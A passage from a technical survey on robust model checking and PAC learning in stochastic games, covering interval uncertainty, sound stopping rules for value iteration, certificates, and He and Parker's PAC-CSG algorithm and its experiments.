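Every kernel in the intervals must also allow exactly the same transitions. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) shows why this condition matters. Chatterjee studied how much the value of a zero-sum game with known probabilities changes if those probabilities are slightly wrong. His results cover parity objectives, which can express properties such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again".

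The value changes continuously with the transition probabilities as long as the same transitions remain possible, but it can jump, even from 1 to 0, when a transition becomes possible or impossible.

Chatterjee argues that the condition is often realistic, because engineers usually know which transitions are possible even when they must estimate the probabilities. For turn-based games, where only one player chooses in each state, he also proves that an optimal strategy for the estimated model stays nearly optimal if the estimation errors are small enough.

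Other researchers have studied robust verification of games in more restricted settings. He and Parker cite work by Pablo Castro and Pedro D'Argenio on turn-based games whose uncertainty sets are polytopes, which include intervals. They also cite work by Raphaël Berthon and colleagues on qualitative properties, which concern whether an event is certain or possible, not its exact probability.

### When can the calculation stop?

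For properties without a deadline, He and Parker's tool stops when the largest relative change between two rounds is small. They acknowledge that this test doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

The error can be large even without players or intervals. Suppose a system succeeds with probability one in ten million at each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of eventually succeeding is 0.5. The estimate starts at zero and grows so slowly that a relative tolerance of one in a million stops the calculation after about 900,000 rounds, at an estimate of about 0.083.

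These estimates of the probability of reaching a goal approach the true value from below. An estimate of 0.083 is therefore a valid but weak guarantee for a robot trying to succeed, but a user who reads it as an attacker's greatest possible chance of success will badly underestimate the risk.

Computing a second sequence of estimates from above, and stopping when the two sequences are close, can fail. In the snowball game with probabilities of 1/3, the upper estimate starts at 1 and stays there. Hiding appears to guarantee a win, because it wins against a throw and otherwise leads back to a state whose estimate is 1. Every estimate from 0.5 to 1 stays the same after an update.

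The problem comes from end components, which are sets of states where the players can together keep the game forever. Here the hiding place alone is an end component. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) proposed a stopping rule based on upper estimates, but Grobelna and colleagues report that it can fail to converge in games with end components. They also report that an even earlier rule could return upper estimates below the true value.

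Grobelna and colleagues' method finds the end components that keep the upper estimate too high and lowers that estimate to the best value a player can get by leaving. In the snowball game, leaving means running while the opponent waits. If the estimate for staying put is 1, running is worth 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which becomes the new upper estimate. The next round gives 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, and the estimates approach 1/2. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the gap between the upper and lower estimates always shrinks to within any chosen accuracy, which gives such games their first sound stopping rule. In the worst case, the number of rounds is still doubly exponential in the number of states.

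The rule covers zero-sum games with known probabilities. He and Parker's expansion turns a zero-sum interval game into such a game, so the rule should work for interval games too. With margins of 1/12, the upper estimates would be 1, 7/12, 4/9 and so on, approaching the robust value of 3/8. Grobelna and colleagues leave an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work. For general-sum games, He and Parker only monitor the change in the players' total value, and no comparable rule is available.

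In games without a deadline, a player may have no optimal strategy, although He and Parker's Lemma 1 states that each player has one that needs no memory. Suppose the runner in the snowball game never slips, so running while the opponent waits always leads home. The runner can win with probability 0.999 by running with probability 0.001 in each round, and can get as close to 1 as desired by lowering that probability further. No strategy wins with probability exactly 1, because a runner who never runs may never get home, and one who sometimes runs may be hit by a snowball. The game therefore has a value of 1 but no optimal strategy for the runner, so a model checker can only return a nearly optimal one.

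### Answers that come with a proof

A user can also ask the solver for evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. Such evidence is called a certificate.

Suppose a solver reports that the runner's value in the snowball game with margins of 1/12 is 3/8. A checker can confirm that the true value is no higher by applying the update to 3/8 and checking that the result is at most 3/8, because any set of estimates that the update doesn't raise is an upper bound on the true values.

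The same method can't confirm the lower bound, because an estimate of 0.9 also stays the same after an update, so the solver must also supply a strategy. Running with probability 1/2 in each round is enough. If the opponent throws, the runner wins with probability 1/2. If the opponent always waits, the runner eventually gets home or gets wet, with worst-case probabilities in the ratio 1/4 to 5/12, which gives a 3/8 chance of getting home. The opponent can't push the runner's chance below 3/8 by waiting for some rounds before throwing either.

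*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops certificates for models with one player. Its authors proved the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and used it to generate a formally verified checker. The solver can remain fast and unverified because the checker rejects wrong certificates. Producing the certificates takes only small changes to existing algorithms and moderate extra time. The authors plan to extend the method to games.

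*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) studies certificates for games, in part for the probability with which a player can keep the game inside a chosen set of states. The certificate also describes a strategy, which may be randomised, and a checker only has to test a list of constraints to verify it.

A checker for an interval game would also have to find the worst distribution for each joint action, which the greedy method does with little computation. For a general-sum game, the certificate would consist of the equilibrium and an upper bound on what each player could gain by deviating under any kernel in the intervals.

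## Learning that ends in a certificate

The model checker in the previous section needs the user to supply its intervals. A learner can instead build them from samples, run the checker, and keep sampling until the answer is precise enough. The result applies to the particular game it sampled and has a stated accuracy and probability of error. When the aim is to check a property of an unknown system, researchers call this statistical model checking.

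### What a learner has to know in advance

Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and wants to know the probability of eventually getting heads. The answer is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it has two tails. No finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why samples alone give no guarantee for properties without a deadline.

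Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first method with PAC guarantees for such properties in stochastic games. Their games are turn-based. One player, Max, tries to reach a goal, and the other, Min, tries to prevent it. The method has two versions:

- In the *black-box* version, the learner knows a number p_min that no positive transition probability falls below.
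- In the *grey-box* version, it also knows how many possible next states each action has.

The learner counts transitions and, after n tries of an action, lowers each observed frequency by a margin c = √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ), where δ′ is the allowed error probability for that transition. The lowered frequencies add up to less than one. The learner treats the missing probability as failure when it computes a lower bound on Max's chance of success, and as success for the upper bound.

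For example, suppose that in five tries an action led to the goal once and to a dead end four times. With δ′ = 0.1, c is about 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.32 and Max's chance is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, c is below 0.05 and the two bounds are about 0.1 apart.

End components (sets of states where play can stay forever) keep the upper bound too high, as in the snowball game, and here the learner has to recognise them from samples. If an action can leave the set, it does so with probability at least p_min on each try, so the chance of never seeing it leave in n tries is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, that chance is below 0.001 after 688 tries. A grey-box learner doesn't need this statistical test, because it can tell when it has seen every next state.

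Both versions had 30 minutes for each of 16 benchmark problems. With its extra knowledge, the grey-box version brought the two bounds within 0.01 of each other on 15. The black-box version brought them within 0.1 on only six, and on five the bounds never moved from 0 and 1. Even so, on all but one of these problems, an earlier method would have needed more than 10³⁰⁰ steps before its first update.

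### Looking at the data more than once

These learners alternate between sampling and checking, and stop when the bounds are close enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed beforehand, but here the data determine when to stop. If a learner keeps checking, such an interval will at some point exclude the true value.

Kueffner and colleagues found that most methods of this kind use the whole error probability δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs. Ashok and colleagues avoid the mistake by allowing δ/2 for the first round, δ/4 for the second and so on, which adds up to δ.

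A less wasteful remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however long sampling continues. Kueffner and colleagues tested several of these on Markov decision processes. On average, these methods needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

### Two players who learn separately

Ashok and colleagues assume that their learner can choose Min's actions during training, or that Min plays fairly. In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis explain why some cooperation from Min is necessary. If Min can move straight to the goal at the start, it can do so in every training play, losing each one but preventing Max from learning anything about the rest of the game.

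In the paper's own method, the players cooperate during training but share very little. Each runs its own algorithm, sees the state only when it is about to move, and never learns the other's actions. Neither player could estimate the kernel from this information, so they work backwards from a last step instead. At each state and step, the player whose turn it is tries its actions repeatedly and keeps one that does well enough. Unexplored states count as extra goals, which gives both players a reason to visit them.

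Since the property has no deadline, the players choose the last step using a known bound L on the *expected conditional distance*. For each strategy of Min, one of Max's best responses reaches the goal soonest on average, counting only the plays that reach it. The expected conditional distance is the largest of these average times over all of Min's strategies.

An example shows why a short horizon can mislead. Suppose Min chooses between two actions:

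- Action a leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a dead end.
- Action b leads to the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing.

Repeating b forever leads to the goal with certainty, so Min should choose a. But within 100 steps, repeating b reaches the goal less than 10% of the time, which makes b look much better for Min. Only after about 1,600 steps does b become the worse choice. In the full game, where Max moves first, the expected conditional distance is 1,001.

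Asadi and colleagues show that a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the value of the game by at most ε/2. For ε = 0.1, that is about 20,000 steps in this example. With A actions, on the order of S³ · A · L⁷ / ε¹⁰ samples suffice, up to logarithms. This bound is polynomial, but L⁷ alone is about 10²¹ in this four-state game.

They also write that the expected conditional distance is finite in every game. This is wrong under the printed definition, because Min may randomise. Suppose Min can either wait or let Max reach the goal at each step. If Min lets Max through with probability q each time, Max takes 1/q steps on average, and q can be as small as Min likes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover games in which Min can safely stall.

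### An algorithm for simultaneous moves

He and Parker's learning algorithm, PAC-CSG, handles two players who move at the same time and whose interests may partly agree. A central learner controls both of them during training. It knows the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The learner repeats these steps:

1. Put an L1 confidence set around each row of P̂, using the radius of Weissman and colleagues from the second section.
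2. Let α be the largest of these radii, and compute Δ = ½ · R · H² · α, the bound from the same section on how far a player's value can be from its value under P̂. (R is the largest reward per step.)
3. If Δ ≤ ε/4, run a robust solver on the sets and stop. The output is either a joint policy or a declaration that the game has no exact stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the players' choices depend only on the current state.
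4. Otherwise, choose a joint policy that leads to rarely visited rows, play it several times and update the counts.

The sets have to be valid at every check, so after n visits to a row the learner uses an error probability proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)). These fractions sum to 1 across all n, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the sets contain the true kernel P⁰ throughout.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PAC-CSG stops after a bounded number of plays. If the true game has an exact stationary equilibrium, the algorithm returns an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is at most ε below that of the best exact one.

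### Exploring for the worst case

In step 4, the learner treats the two players as one and solves a robust Markov decision process. A play receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches a row with too few visits, and nothing after that. The learner picks the joint policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching such a row. As long as the sets contain P⁰, the real probability is at least as high, which would not be guaranteed for a policy chosen for its best case.

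He and Parker assume that the players can reach every relevant row with probability at least p_reach. The number of plays that suffices is then of order

R² · H⁴ · S² · A_1A_2 / (p_reach · ε²),

up to logarithms. One factor of S comes from the number of rows, and the other from the difficulty of estimating a whole row in L1 distance.

The printed definition of p_reach is very strict because it takes the lowest probability over all kernels with the same possible transitions, including those in which a necessary transition almost never happens. If the only way into a room is a transition with true probability 1/2, and play otherwise ends, then p_reach is zero. The code avoids this by assuming that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.00001. In this example p_reach would then be 0.00001, and each round of exploration would take more than 400,000 plays. The proof seems to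 need much less, because on the way to a rarely visited row, play passes only through well-visited ones, whose sets are already small.

### Why the equilibrium carries over

Suppose the solver returns a joint policy π from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, under any kernel in the confidence sets. If the sets contain P⁰, the same bound holds under P⁰, so π is an ε-equilibrium of the true game. This guarantee requires a correct solver, and the robustness test printed in He and Parker's earlier paper contains the mistake described in the previous section.

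None of this depends on the stopping rule. A learner who only wants an ε-equilibrium could run the solver earlier and stop as soon as it finds one. The condition Δ ≤ ε/4 is there to guarantee a good total payoff:

1. Let π\* be the exact stationary equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the true game. A player's values under any two kernels in the sets differ by at most 2Δ, since each is within Δ of the value under P̂.
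2. Replacing P⁰ with another kernel in the sets can therefore raise the value of a deviation by 2Δ and lower the value of π\* by 2Δ. No deviation from π\* gains more than 4Δ ≤ ε, so π\* is among the policies that the solver can return.
3. The two players' total payoff under π\* also falls by at most 4Δ. Since the solver returns the policy with the highest worst-case total, its choice earns at most ε less than π\* in the true game.

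When Δ is this small, the learner could do without a robust solver. The same reasoning shows that no deviation from π\* gains more than 2Δ under P̂. The learner could therefore choose the policy with the highest total payoff among the 2Δ-equilibria of the estimated game. In the true game, this policy would also be an ε-equilibrium with a total payoff within ε of the best.

### Declaring that no equilibrium exists

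He and Parker analyse whether an equilibrium exists using the *Nash margin* of a joint policy. This is the minimum, over all players, states and deviations, of the player's value under the policy minus its value after deviating. Keeping the same policy counts as a deviation and gives a difference of zero, so the margin is never positive. The margin is the negative of the equilibrium gap, and it equals zero exactly when the policy is an equilibrium.

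Some of their results would allow a larger Δ for equilibria with a positive margin, but no such equilibria exist. Their bound on the loss in total payoff therefore applies only once Δ has fallen to ε/4.

By step 2 above, if the true game has an exact stationary equilibrium, the solver has at least one policy to return. So if a solver that never misses an every-kernel equilibrium finds none, the true game has no exact stationary equilibrium. He and Parker assume such a solver, but the PRISM-games solver can miss these equilibria, as the example with the gamble and the room in the previous section showed.

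Even a perfect solver would rarely make the declaration. Step 2 also applies to approximate equilibria: a policy with a gap of η in the true game has a gap of at most η + 4Δ under every kernel in the sets. With ε = 0.2 and Δ = 0.04, the solver could return any 0.04-equilibrium of the true game. He and Parker state that every finite game has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. If that holds for stationary policies, a perfect solver always finds a policy to return unless Δ is exactly ε/4. The declaration can therefore be useful only in games that lack approximate stationary equilibria.

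Nor does it rule out equilibria in which the players' choices change over time. A game with a deadline always has one of these.

### Six small games

He and Parker tested PAC-CSG on six games, with ten runs each and δ = 0.05. The table shows the main results for ε = 0.1. The Hide-or-Run results are for the version without a deadline.

| Game | What it tests | Exact stationary equilibrium? | Result |
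|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic Preferences | Detecting non-existence | No | Non-existence declared in 10 of 10 runs |
| Hide-or-Run | An optimum that players can only approach | No | ε-equilibrium in every run |
| Delayed Coordination | Rewards that take several cooperative steps | Yes | Same payoff as exact solution |
| Mixed NE | Equilibria that need randomising | Yes | Same payoff as exact solution |
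| Safe vs. Risky | Actions that differ in their sensitivity to errors | Yes | Same payoff as exact solution |
| Traffic Merge | Safe coordination over several steps | Yes | Same payoff as exact solution |

The exact solutions come from running PRISM-games with the true probabilities. The theorem would have allowed a loss of 0.1.

Hide-or-Run resembles the snowball game without slipping, which has no optimal strategy. The learned policy hides with probability 0.999. The algorithm returned this approximate equilibrium in every run and never reported that no equilibrium exists. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will detect every game without an exact equilibrium.

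In Cyclic Preferences, the declaration agrees with He and Parker's description of the game. But either the game also has no approximate stationary equilibria or the solver missed one. If the solver missed one, the declaration was correct but the theorem doesn't justify it.

He and Parker also compared four ways of exploring, with the same stopping rule and ε = 0.2. The figures are millions of plays.

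| Exploration | Safe vs. Risky | Traffic Merge | Cyclic Preferences | Delayed Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | 5.90 | 6.90 | 18.41 | 42.95 |
| Best-case planning | 5.90 | 6.90 | 18.41 | 43.15 |
| Always the least-visited row | 6.09 | 16.22 | 19.07 | 44.92 |
| Uniformly random actions | 11.61 | 7.02 | 46.84 | 730.09 |

In Delayed Coordination, the players have to cooperate in three states in a row to reach the goal. Random play seldom reaches it, so it needs 17 times as many plays as worst-case planning. Worst-case planning needs almost as many plays as best-case planning in these games, although the proof depends on planning for the worst case.

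In one run of Delayed Coordination, a single row held up learning. It stayed almost unvisited for much of the run and kept Δ at its highest level while the learner steadily covered the other rows. He and Parker also solved the game at intermediate points. The resulting policy earned a total of 0 for about the first third of the run, then 1, and reached the optimum of 2 only just before the end. Stopping early would have produced a suboptimal policy, even though the final result was far more accurate than the theorem requires.

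### Where 5.9 million plays go

The version of Safe vs. Risky in the second table has four states, four joint actions and a deadline of three steps. With R = 1 and H = 3, Δ is 4.5α. It has to fall to ε/4 = 0.05, so α has to fall to about 0.011. The error probability for the sets is 0.025, shared among up to 16 rows, so the radius after n visits to a row is

α = √( (2/n) · ln( 14 · 16 · n(n + 1) / 0.025 ) ).

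This reaches 0.011 after about 580,000 visits. The total of 5.9 million plays is about ten times as large because the learner has to cover several rows and each three-step play can visit only a few of them.

About three quarters of the visits to each row are needed only so that the learner can check the sets at any time. If it checked each row only once, after a number of visits fixed in advance, the factor n(n + 1) would disappear and about 147,000 visits would be enough. Confidence sequences like those of Kueffner and colleagues might avoid some of these extra visits. Their sequences have been tested only with one player, but the statistics of a single row are the same in a game.

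The formula for Δ is also pessimistic. In the tests with ε = 0.1, the solver's estimates of the total payoff were within about 0.003 of the true values.

He and Parker then varied the size of this game. The number of plays grew roughly like H^3.94 and (1/ε)^2.11, close to the fourth and second powers in the theorem. At that rate, a game with 15 steps takes nearly 600 times as many plays as one with three. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the learner can't stop until the radius is small enough, however easy the game is. The experiment confirms that the program behaves as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show that the game is this hard to learn.

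The growth was slower than the theorem allows, with an exponent of 1.44 in the number of states and 0.89 in the number of joint actions. The largest runs took about five hours each.

### What the guarantee assumes

PAC-CSG works for two players, and both must follow the central exploration plan. Players with competing interests might refuse, since exploration can require actions that are bad for them. The learner also needs a correct list of possible transitions. If the list leaves out a real transition, the confidence sets exclude P⁰ however much data the learner collects.

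For properties without a deadline, He and Parker replace H with S/p_T. Every joint policy that eventually reaches a target must do so within S steps with probability at least p_T. The bound on the number of plays then grows like S⁶/p_T⁴. If the players can stall for as long as they like, no positive p_T exists. Hide-or-Run is such a game, so the theorem doesn't cover its version without a deadline.

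The guarantee covers estimation error but not later changes in the environment. In Safe vs. Risky, the final sets allow each row of the transition kernel to differ from its estimate by at most 0.011 in L1 distance. If 0.01 of the probability in each row moves from one next state to another after training, the row changes by 0.02 in L1 distance, which can take the new kernel outside the sets. By the same error bound, a player's gain from deviating could then rise by up to 0.18, on top of the 0.2 the guarantee already allows.

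A learner could add a fixed margin for such changes to every radius. But with a margin above 0.011, Δ would never fall to ε/4 in this game, so the learner would never stop. It would need a looser stopping rule, and the enlarged sets might have no every-kernel equilibrium at that ε.
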